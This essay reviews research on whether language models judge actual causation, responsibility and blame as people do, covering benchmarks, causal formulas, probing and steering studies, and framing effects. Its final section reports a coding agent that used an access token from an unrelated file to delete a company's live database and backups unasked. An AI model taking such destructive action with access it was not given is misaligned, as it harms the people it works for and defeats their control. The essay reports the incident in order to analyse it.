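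Even people may get limited help from having made a movement themselves when a text leaves the intention behind it open. Suppose a man puts his hand into a woman's bag while she is out of the room. He may be stealing her purse, or she may have asked him to fetch her phone. The hand movement could be the same in both cases, so an observer who simulated it perfectly would still not know which he was doing. To find out, the observer would need to know what she had said to him and what he did next, both of which can be put into words.

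## Judging which person or event caused an outcome

Judging what people caused takes more than knowing what they intended. If two thieves go for the same purse, both intend to steal it, but only the one who gets there first causes the owner to lose it. The owner would have lost it anyway, because the second thief would have taken it a moment later. Choosing between the thieves requires identifying the actual cause, the particular event that brought about a particular outcome. General causal knowledge, such as the fact that thieves cause losses, doesn't help with this.

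### The but-for test

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. If not, the event is a "but-for" cause. Skipping the car's service is a but-for cause if a mechanic would have found the worn part.

The test fails when two events happen together and either would have been enough to cause the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest, so neither passes the test, and the fire seems to have no cause. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, both pass.

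People don't reason this way about the first kind of case. *Prompt Segmentation and Annotation Optimisation* (2026) reprints a test story in which a coffee shop makes a profit if anyone orders coffee, and four regular customers all do. A typical person is supposed to say that one of them, Drew, caused the profit.

The but-for test also fails when there is a backup cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. By this test, Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter, but it plainly did.

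### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the idea behind the test but allowed it to run under special conditions. On their definition, an event caused an outcome if:

1. both happened;
2. with certain other facts held in place, the outcome would not have happened without the event; and
3. the description of the event includes nothing superfluous, such as Suzy's sneezing while she threw.

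The second condition solves the problem of the bottle. The story can be written as three equations, in which 1 means that something happens and 0 that it doesn't:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy's rock hits)

bottle shatters = max(Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits).

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we suppose Billy didn't throw, the bottle still shatters, whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause.

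Halpern and Pearl's original definition was more permissive because it also let one imagine that other facts had been different, with a further condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Under that definition, the match caused the forest fire because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning. The later version allows facts to be held fixed only as they actually were, so the match and the lightning are a cause together, and each is only part of it.

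The answer also depends on which facts the equations include. If they record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, they treat Suzy and Billy identically, and the original definition counts both throws as causes. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can argue about which description fits the world. But *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the definition assumes somebody has already written the equations. A reader of a story, human or machine, has to write them before applying the definition.

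### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is or isn't a cause on this definition, yet one vote in a landslide seems to matter less than one vote in a close election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build a scale on the original definition. If an act was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. If the act was not a cause, its degree is 0.

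Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. One voter switching sides would not change the winner. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and this voter could have reversed it. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is instead 6–5, each of the six majority voters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have none.

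Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because it takes one change, Billy not throwing, to make her throw decisive. This figure depends on ruling out the possibility that Billy throws with perfect aim and misses. If that were allowed, her responsibility would be 1, because his rock did not in fact hit, so nothing would need to change.

The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, each of the six majority voters is fully responsible for the result. This makes sense for judging whether each voter could have prevented the result, but not for dividing responsibility among them. To divide it, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference each agent makes on joining a group, across every possible joining order. If the shares total 1, each majority voter would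 get 1/6 in the close election and 1/11 in the landslide.

Chockler and Halpern's "responsibility" measures causal responsibility, and they deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions. They add a separate degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible. Suppose one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

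### What people take into account

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a merry-go-round horse that can support only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. It would have held if either child had stayed off, so the formula gives each a responsibility of 1. People tend to say Billy caused it to break, because he broke a rule. The formula alone doesn't take account of what is normal, but Halpern reviews a refinement of the definition that does.

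The formula also has trouble with omissions. In another story, a machine breaks down because Janet, whose job is to oil it, forgets. Kate from Human Resources notices and does nothing. The formula gives a responsibility of 1 to both of them, and to anyone else in the factory who had an oil can, because any of them could have prevented the breakdown. People normally choose among such causes by favoring actions over omissions, and omissions that breach a duty over other omissions. Yet the expected answer, based on a survey, is that Kate did cause the breakdown even though oiling wasn't her job, presumably in part because she had noticed the problem.

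When several events were all necessary for an outcome, their order doesn't affect the formula, but people tend to pick the last one as the cause unless an earlier event determined what followed.

Knowledge and intention also affect the answers. In one example, an employer tells two gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser. Alex puts it in a blue can but tells Benni that it is in the green one, which contains a different chemical. The two chemicals together dry out the plants. The damage wouldn't have happened if Benni hadn't used the green can, but the majority answer is that he didn't cause it.

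Some of those people may have meant that Benni wasn't to blame. A model that says he caused the damage would then disagree with them about how to use the word "cause" rather than about what happened in the garden. The instructions to human graders in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* avoid some of this confusion by asking about responsibility. They list contribution, the ability to act otherwise, knowledge or control, and duty as factors to consider, of which the formula measures only contribution.

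### Early tests of language models

For MoCa, Nie and colleagues took 144 stories like these from 20 cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the label on 43.1% of the stories, while guessing would give about a third. They also recorded features of each story, such as norm violation, awareness and order, and found that these affected models' answers quite differently from people's.

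*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused 142 of the stories and added 58 questions about whether an event was necessary or sufficient for an outcome. The best of twelve models scored 54.5%, compared with 38% for guessing. Training in extended reasoning seemed to help little. o3-mini, which had such training, and GPT-4o both scored 54%, although o3-mini scored 90% at counting objects and GPT-4o scored 6.5%.

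Kazemi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong about 44 of the 45 stories labelled "ambiguous", 24 of the 49 labelled "no", and 10 of the 48 labelled "yes". Without the ambiguous stories, its score on the stories would have been 65% rather than 45%. Recognising an ambiguous story means predicting how a group will split, which is different from judging a cause. The label is also unstable. One story counted as ambiguous because 15 people said yes and 10 said no, and one more "yes" would have changed the label.

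The errors on "no" stories suggest that the model attributed causation too readily. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) found the same tendency using 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence did not establish that a treatment worked. Every model tested systematically inferred that the treatments were effective. People are also prone to this error.

Kazemi and colleagues also thought Gemini sometimes missed the role of norms. In their example, a computer deletes some emails because Alice and Zoe log in at the same time, which Alice is allowed to do and Zoe isn't. They say people tend not to regard Alice as a cause, whereas Gemini did. But their list of examples gives "yes" as the expected answer to whether Alice was a cause, so this example does not establish their claim.

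### Supplying the steps

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested whether models do better with an explicit procedure. They started from the 187 stories in an older test, BIG-Bench Hard, and removed 54 that were duplicates, lacked essential information or asked about intention. They added 30 items by asking about a different event in an existing story. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite 155 of these 163 items six times each, changing the setting and details but not the causal structure. The resulting test, HCR-Bench, has 1,093 items, and the answer to 53.8% of them is "yes".

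Their procedure, HCR-Reasoner, has three steps:

1. The model lists the relevant events and their order.
2. For each possible cause, it judges whether the event was necessary for the outcome, sufficient for it, and an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense. It also judges whether the event broke a norm and whether someone knowingly brought about a foreseeable bad result.
3. A fixed rule combines these judgements. An event that was both necessary and sufficient counts as a cause. If several events were each sufficient, the earliest counts, with norms and intentions used to decide between simultaneous ones. An actual cause that wasn't sufficient counts if it broke a norm or was a knowing act. Failing that, it counts only if its place in the order makes it the most responsible.

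On the merry-go-round, both children were necessary and neither was sufficient, so the rule picks Billy because he wasn't allowed on.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models.

| Model | Unaided | Steps 1 and 2 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
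| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 56.1 | 67.2 |

All nine models scored 2 to 13 points higher with the full procedure. For most of them, nearly all of the improvement came from the rule in the third step. Just telling models to think step by step changed scores by less than three points in either direction. The last two models in the table were trained in extended reasoning, but without the procedure they scored little better than they would have by always answering "yes".

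Zhang and colleagues argue that models rely too much on the but-for test and overlook sufficiency and normality. The evidence is thin. Their main example is a single answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to the story about the gardeners. The answer mentioned that Alex had misled Benni, but concluded that Benni had caused the damage because the plants would have survived without his act. It didn't address whether his act would have been enough alone or whether he had broken a norm. A statistical analysis also suggested that GPT-4's accuracy under the procedure depended heavily on its judgements of necessity and too little on its judgements of actual causation, but found no such pattern for Claude.

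With the procedure, Claude correctly answered that Benni was not the cause, agreeing with the majority but probably for a different reason. Its explanation was that Alex's mistake came earlier and so carried more responsibility. In another story, a model judged a man who slipped to be more responsible because his step came later, closer to the damage. The rule leaves such comparisons to the model, which can apparently treat either the earlier or the later action as more responsible.

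A bigger problem is that the test is not independent of the procedure. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers to the rewritten stories with the same rule they later gave to the models, without surveying people again, and every answer agreed with the rule. A model that made all the right judgements in the second step would therefore score close to 100%, whether or not the rule describes how people think. The answers to the original stories do come from surveys, and GPT-4 improved from 62% to 75% on the questions about causes in those stories. But that test is not fully independent either, because the rewritten stories keep the logic of the originals, so the rule must fit most of the originals too.

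### Newer results

These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about current ones. More recent studies address somewhat different questions. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared people's and models' estimates of how likely an effect is, given its possible causes. The correlation reached about 0.85 when models reasoned step by step, but such estimates do not involve choosing who caused something. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, models with extended reasoning held patients almost as responsible for their disease as people did, with an average rating of 3.91 out of 5 against 3.94, while other models held them less responsible. According to the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), counterfactual questions still get limited attention in tests of models.

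### Published stories in the training data

Many of these stories may have been in the models' training data. The originals come from published papers, Nie and colleagues released theirs with the data, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard reused them. The paper that reprints the coffee-shop story gives the expected answer beside it.

If models had memorised the answers, however, they should have done better than 43% or 54%. Comparing scores on the original and rewritten stories gives another check. Zhang and colleagues say that all models did worse on the rewritten stories, but in their figures for unaided models, only four of the six tested on both sets did worse, by between one and four points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better, though GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it did the rewriting. The small differences suggest that memorised answers contributed little to the scores.

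Models might still benefit indirectly from familiar material. *Caliper* (2026) points out that a good score on a standard test of causal reasoning may come from inference or from familiarity with word pairs such as "smoking" and "cancer". The papers behind these stories also explain why people single out rule-breakers. A model that has read them might know about the effect of norms but, like Claude with the gardeners, not consider norms when it answers.

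### Missing experience or missing procedure

Most models improved by several points when given a written procedure, mainly because it gave them a rule for combining their judgements. The procedure gave them no experience of causing anything, so it should not have helped much if they had failed for lack of that experience. This suggests that they lacked a procedure instead, but the evidence is only moderate because the answers were bound to agree with the rule.

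The human scores are better evidence. Four people answered 100 questions from HCR-Bench and scored between 60% and 69%, with an average of 65.75%. Despite a lifetime of experience in causing things, they did about as well as the better unaided models. Low scores are to be expected because the "correct" answer is the majority's, and on some stories the majority was slim. For the same reason, a score of 65% doesn't show that a model understands causation any worse than these people do.

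People may learn norms partly by being told off. If so, the procedure gives models a written substitute for that experience. But if a substitute works, the experience is not necessary to make the judgement. The substitute is crude because the rule distinguishes events only by whether they broke a norm, so forgetting to oil a machine and forgetting to give a patient insulin count as the same kind of lapse.

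## Judging intention, excuse and blame

People would normally blame a nurse who forgets a patient's insulin more than a mechanic who forgets to oil a machine. They might not blame the nurse at all if a colleague had wrongly recorded the dose as given. To decide whether she is to blame for harm she caused, people have to judge what she intended, what she owed the patient and what she could have done.

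### From cause to blame

In the model of blame that Malle published with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe in 2014, an observer first notices that something violates a norm and identifies a person who caused it. This path model then divides in two:

- If the person caused it intentionally, blame depends on their reasons, and a good enough reason justifies the act.
- If they caused it unintentionally, blame depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

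If every answer is either yes (1) or no (0), a rough formula for someone who caused a bad event is

blame = I × (1 − J) + (1 − I) × O × C,

where I stands for intention, J for justification, O for obligation and C for capacity. Real blame comes in degrees, but the formula shows that the factors do not simply add up. If a driver hits a cyclist by accident, failed brakes may be a complete excuse. If the driver was aiming at the cyclist, they are no excuse at all.

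*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which builds on this model and two older ones, gives the example of an artillery exercise. A general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning building A, but the platoon leader and a soldier do. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, and the soldier carries it out, injuring the workers.

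All three men helped to cause the injuries, so causation does not distinguish them. The platoon leader chose building A deliberately but may not have wanted to hurt anyone, so it is unclear whether he injured the workers intentionally. The answer hardly affects whether he is to blame. If he injured them intentionally, nothing in the story justifies it, because building B was available. If not, he still had a duty not to endanger them and could easily have avoided doing so.

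The general did not know about the workers, so he did not injure them intentionally. How much he is to blame depends on whether he should have had the buildings checked. Someone who thinks a general may rely on his officers will blame him very little.

The soldier is the hardest case. If he injured the workers intentionally, his reason was an order, and people disagree about how far an order justifies harming someone. If he didn't, blame depends on whether he ought to have refused or warned the general, and whether he realistically could have. New information can move a person from one path to the other. If the general had read a report about the workers that morning, observers would ask about his reasons rather than his duty to check.

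Neither path mentions a feeling such as resentment, so a model could follow either without one.

### How closely models match expert verdicts

The same study, from October 2026, tested how well models make these judgements. The researchers wrote 472 short stories about accidents, workplace mistakes, military strikes and similar events, varying what each person knew, intended and could do. They also rewrote 864 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each person in the constructed stories and one person in each Reddit story, they asked separately how responsible and how blameworthy the person was, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers.

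Two experts in social psychology independently answered all 8,800 questions, including Chinese and English versions. They gave the same answer to 86.8% of them. The researchers kept those 7,639 questions and tested 32 models on them with four kinds of prompt. Grok-4.3 did best, matching the experts' exact answer 58.00% of the time. When the researchers compared how models and experts ranked the people within each constructed story, Grok-4.3's rankings had an average correlation of 0.627 with the experts' rankings.

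These results are better than guessing, but not by a huge margin. Always giving the most common answer matched the experts on about 41% of the responsibility questions. The nine models accessed through companies' services averaged 54.5% on these questions, while the 23 others, many of them very small, averaged 38.6%.

Exact agreement with the experts probably understates what the models can do. The experts worked from written definitions of the four levels and had a practice round, whereas the models' prompts only listed the four words. A model might therefore rate people "medium" wherever the experts rated them "high" and still distinguish between people in the same way. There is some sign of this in the results for blame, where models on average matched the experts' exact answers less often than on responsibility (39.8% against 43.1%) but ranked people more accurately (0.400 against 0.348).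 However, removing the questions on which the experts disagreed probably made the test easier.

Stories about chains of command were especially difficult for the models. Grok-4.3's correlation for responsibility fell from 0.665 in ordinary stories to 0.320 in stories like the one about the general, where no model exceeded 0.33. Grok-4.3's correlation for blame fell much less, from 0.757 to about 0.65. Models may be better at judging who deserves criticism for an order than how responsibility passes up and down the ranks.

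Telling models to consider intention, obligation and three other factors before answering raised their average accuracy from 40.5% to 41.9%, while telling them to think step by step raised it to 43.1%. The prompt listing the factors gave no rule for combining judgements about them, and in the tests of actual causation, models had improved mainly when they received such a rule. But the researchers also wrote a program that received the correct yes-or-no value of each factor and combined them by a fixed rule, and it matched the experts on 46.9% of the blame questions and 33.5% of the responsibility questions, well below the best models. The experts presumably also considered things that yes-or-no values leave out, such as how serious a lapse was.

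### Looking for the factors inside the model

The researchers then looked for the factors in the internal activity of five models. They defined the factors as follows:

- intention: the person performed the action deliberately;
- voluntariness: the person acted freely rather than under orders or pressure;
- foreknowledge: the person knew, or should have foreseen, what would happen;
- controllability: the person had the practical means to prevent it;
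- obligation: the person had a duty to prevent it.

This definition of intention concerns the action, while the path model's concerns the harm. Even the general meets this definition, because he deliberately ordered a strike.

For each factor, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the factor's yes-or-no value from the model's internal activity just before the model gives its verdict. With the constructed stories, they always tested the probe on a kind of event absent from its training data, such as drowning after training on road accidents, food allergies and others. In the three larger models, accuracy approached 90% for intention and obligation, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to predict, and results for the other two factors varied between models. At most layers of the larger models, the probes also did better than a classifier given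 only the letter patterns in the story, so they were probably not relying on wording alone.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, the researchers changed the internal activity *h* to

h′ = h ± αv,

where *v* is the direction that the probe associates with a factor, after removing its overlap with the other factors, and α is the size of the push. A push towards "intentional" should raise responsibility or blame, and a push the other way should lower it. To pass, the push had to work on significantly more than half of the questions. It also had to do so in three separate comparisons: with the unaltered model, with a push in a random direction, and with a push from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

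The researchers tested 50 combinations of five models, five factors and two kinds of question, one about responsibility and one about blame. When they intervened 60% of the way through the network, 33 combinations passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in every model, for both kinds of question, at 60% and 80% of the way through. Of the five factors, controllability passed least often.

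The study does not explain this order, but the stories suggest a reason. A person's obligation usually follows from a role that the text names, such as parent or supervisor. The verb often shows intention, since people order and choose deliberately but forget by accident. To judge whether someone could have prevented the harm, a reader often has to work out what else they might have done. Controllability here is also narrower than capacity in the path model, because the researchers counted foresight separately.

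The steering results may also arise because the direction for intention is partly a direction for blame itself, since people who act deliberately or neglect a duty generally receive more blame. A push along it could then raise the verdict without affecting how the model represents what the person intended. The comparisons with a random direction and scrambled labels cannot rule this out. The probes identified the factors at least as accurately at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning (73.8% on average), as they did just before the verdict (71.1%), so they cannot have relied only on a finished verdict. But pushes at that earlier point worked in only some models and layers.

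Passing the steering test does not require good judgement either. Llama-3.2-1B passed for intention and obligation, yet its ranking of who was to blame had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.009). All five models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show how Grok-4.3 or any other leading model reaches its verdicts.

### Side effects and fine-tuning

In the path model, people judge whether a harm was intentional before they assign blame. But their judgements of intention seem to depend partly on how bad the outcome was. Suppose Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. People tend to say he killed them intentionally. If he knows the gadget will help babies, and cares just as little, they are less inclined to say he helped them intentionally. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua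 Knobe.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether models show the effect before and after post-training, which they call fine-tuning. They used 80 scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10, answering each scenario 283 times to match the number of people in an earlier study. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

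| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The difference for people was 3.15, but this figure comes from only 22 participants, who saw 20 of the 80 scenarios.

One interpretation is that predicting text does not teach a model to judge intention as people do, even though the text presumably contains many such judgements. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that pretrained models learn a latent form of the asymmetry, and that fine-tuning strengthens it by rewarding consistent answers that people like.

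The pretrained models may have been bad at using the rating scale. Their prompt contained a scenario, a question and the word "Answer", with no examples of ratings. A model that picked numbers without regard to the story would show no asymmetry, and the pretrained models' average ratings all lay between 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of side effect. These models can answer some questions (pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 63% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 68% after fine-tuning), but choosing the right fact is different from rating an intention. Researchers could check this by asking a pretrained model to rate a deliberate push and an accidental stumble. If it doesn't rate the push as more intentional, its answers about side effects are not evidence of what it learned from text. Researchers could also avoid the scale by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "on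 purpose" and "by accident" as continuations of each story.

Raimondi and colleagues removed the asymmetry from the fine-tuned models by replacing the activity at one layer with the pretrained version's activity on the same story, then letting the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the calculation. At the best layer, the difference fell to 0.03 or less in all three models tested. They conclude that the effect resides in particular layers. However, replacing the activity at one layer also discards what the earlier fine-tuned layers contributed to it, so the effect may not arise in that layer alone.

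Even if the change from pretraining to fine-tuning is real, it is weak evidence that experience matters, because fine-tuning gave the models no experience of causing side effects or being blamed for them. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to condemn harm strongly rather than to judge intention. That would explain why the largest Gemma model rated harmful side effects at 9.83, close to the top of the scale, and why its difference was almost twice the human one.

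### Verdicts that depend on the telling

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested whether verdicts depend on how someone tells the story, using 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about as many as expected by chance, since 8.3% changed when the models judged the same post again. Rewriting the post as a third-person story changed 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping the first person but removing the forum's way of speaking changed 21.3%.

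In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for tea, since caffeine often made her very anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. The new sentence doesn't change what he intended, owed her or could have done, but it makes him sound less willing to consider her side, and some people might react the same way. The study did not ask people to judge the altered posts, so it cannot show whether models' judgments are less stable than people's.

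The rewriting may also have changed more than the narrator. The forum has its own conventions about who counts as being in the wrong, and the researchers adapted their instructions to each format. Some verdicts could therefore have changed because the question was slightly different.

Changing only the instructions had large effects too. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The researchers conclude that the format of the question matters more than how the story is told. But they measured these effects on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict, including the least stable ones, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those for changes to the story. The study's rates of change for each verdict, such as 54.0% for "no one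 at fault", also need caution, because together they imply that the edits changed at least 18% of verdicts overall, whereas the study reports 12.4%.

When the models received a post without instructions, they mostly gave advice. They blamed the narrator in 9.2% of these answers, compared with 38.2% when asked for a verdict. These figures are approximate, because another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on 66.1% of them. Still, many of the models' harsh verdicts seem to depend on someone asking for a verdict.

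The four main models date from 2025 or earlier. Four models trained to reason at length changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the test of instructions, so longer reasoning had not solved the problem by then. Models tended to recheck their conclusions in the cases where they disagreed most with one another, probably because hard cases prompted more checking, not because checking made the verdicts worse.

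### Responsible patients and equal treatment

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found that models judged patients' responsibility for their behaviour much as people did, with averages of 4.43 out of 5 for models and 4.42 for people, but disagreed with people about what should follow. When two patients needed the same kidney and one had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, 67.6% of people would give it to the patient who had not, compared with 9.4% of answers from models using extended reasoning and 24.7% from the rest. Most models chose at random between the patients. The models also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9.

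When a model rated a patient highly responsible but still chose at random, its written reasoning usually mentioned the responsibility and then set it aside for fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the fairness ratings. The path model does not imply that a blameworthy person should lose out on a kidney, so refusing to draw that conclusion is not a failure to understand blame.

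Some of the detailed results look like a structured use of excuses. If the patient had stopped the harmful behaviour after the diagnosis, models, like people, held them less responsible for the disease and for missing out on treatment, but hardly less responsible for the behaviour itself. Models assigned much less responsibility and fault if the patient had no access to information about the risk, and did much the same if someone had wrongly told the patient that the behaviour was safe.

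People's ratings barely changed with the patient's knowledge, perhaps because they didn't believe anyone could be unaware of the dangers of heavy drinking. The models cannot have learned their greater sensitivity by copying these participants. They may have learned it from medical ethics, which places great weight on informed choice, or from fine-tuning. In either case, they would be applying a principle learned from text more consistently than people do in this case.

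### Using the right factors or predicting the verdict

These results support two accounts of how models judge blame. In the first, a model reaches a verdict by working out who intended what, who owed what to whom and who could have acted differently. The model's sensitivity to what the patient knew supports this account, as do the probes that work on unfamiliar kinds of event. In the second, a model has learned which features of a story usually accompany blame, and combines them without working out how the people, duties and actions are related. This would explain why a confident sentence from the narrator can reverse a verdict, and why a model that can barely rank people by blame can still pass the steering test. Both accounts may be partly true, and the balance may differ between a model with 1 billion parameters and a leading commercial one.

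The steering test cannot distinguish the path model from a system that adds up incriminating features, because both predict more blame for an intentional act. They differ over how the factors interact. Consider four versions of the accident with the cyclist, in which the driver is either careful or aiming at the cyclist, and the brakes either work or fail without warning. If the path model is right, the state of the brakes should greatly affect how much the careful driver is blamed, but should make no difference for the driver who is aiming. A system that adds up features would treat failed brakes as a partial excuse for both drivers.

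A model might pass this test because people have written so much about brakes and accidents, so researchers could invent an obligation instead. Suppose that in a mining colony, whoever wears a green badge must close a valve at dusk, and one evening nobody does. If the model blames the person with the green badge, and excuses them if the valve was jammed but not if they jammed it on purpose, it is probably not relying on familiar associations with badges and valves. Its verdicts should also stay the same when the narrator changes, or at least change no more than people's do. Running the test on a model that has only been pretrained, with a few worked examples to show the format, would help establish how much of this pattern of judgment came from predicting text.

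## Recognising an action as one's own

The verdicts discussed so far concern other people, but in late April 2026 a coding agent wrote one about itself. Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, reported that the agent had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at the cloud company Railway that held the live data.

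Crane asked the agent why it had done this. By his account, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had broken every principle it had been given. Railway recovered the database, as Abdelwahab confirms in a post for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The confession could be a report of the process that led to the deletion, or an explanation that the model composed afterwards from the log, the running record of instructions, commands and results that the software feeds back to the model. Much of it required only the log. Anyone reading the log could see that Crane had not asked for a deletion and that the agent sent the command without consulting Railway's documentation. But the longer version that Crane quotes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* also includes the claim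 that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, and a guess need not leave any trace in a log. Crane reproduces the command but no reasoning that the agent wrote before sending it, so his readers can't tell whether the agent made this guess or only described one later.

### How people register an action as theirs

People seem to have a way of registering their own movements that doesn't depend on reading a record. According to the comparator model, the brain keeps a copy of each command that it sends to the muscles and uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel and look like. It then compares the prediction with what the senses report:

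mismatch = |actual feedback − predicted feedback|.

When the sensory feedback from a movement closely matches the feedback that was predicted, the person registers the movement as their own. If the mismatch is large, something else was probably involved. Infants who bat at toys get the feedback needed for this comparison, regardless of what they learn about other people's reaches.

The model helps explain why people can't easily tickle themselves. In 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had participants move a robot arm that made a second robot stroke their other palm. The strokes felt more ticklish when the second robot lagged by a fraction of a second. The participants were still causing the strokes, but the feedback no longer arrived when the brain expected it.

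Some people with schizophrenia report that an outside force is moving their hand, even while the hand does what they meant it to do. Frith attributes this to a fault in how the brain compares the predicted sensations of a movement with the actual ones. Such a person could watch a recording and agree that their own hand had moved, so a person can know that they did something without having the sense of agency. The same might be true of a language model.

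The comparator also covers only a small part of what people do. Someone who presses "delete" in the wrong window registers the key press as their own, but learns about the missing files the same way everyone else does. They also can't learn from the comparison why they chose that window.

Psychologists often measure the sense of agency through an effect called intentional binding. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras asked participants to press a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and to judge from a fast-moving clock when each event happened. Participants placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when they judged either event on its own. The action and its effect therefore seemed closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone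 seemed further apart.

People perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. This effect, called intentional binding, may reflect only a belief that one event caused the other, rather than being a mark of voluntary action. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that a cause and its effect also seem closer together when a machine presses the button. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what participants saw when they acted and when they only watched, and found equally strong binding in both cases. If binding measures causal inference, it can't show that people have a special awareness of their own agency. People may infer some of their sense of "I did that" from evidence that a bystander could also use.

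### What a language model could compare

Each token that a language model produces returns to it as input. The model has already calculated a probability for that token, so it has what it needs to compare the token with its prediction. The mismatch would be the token's surprise, −log p, which is the loss that pretraining reduces. In pretraining, however, the next token always comes from somebody else's text, and the model's outputs don't affect it.

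Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models treat their own text differently after post-training. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next token by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every possible token. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers, which is near certainty, and 1.74 on web text, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens.

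Chat answers and web pages differ in many ways, so the researchers also gave five models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all five sets of answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. The pretrained version of Llama showed no such difference. Among post-trained models, the effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion weights and largest at about 70 billion.

Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of surprise. Altering this representation changed the model's uncertainty about what came next, so the model uses it. The representation resembles the comparator's mismatch signal, but low surprise is poor evidence that the model wrote the text, because surprise would also be low for the next line of a national anthem, whoever typed it.

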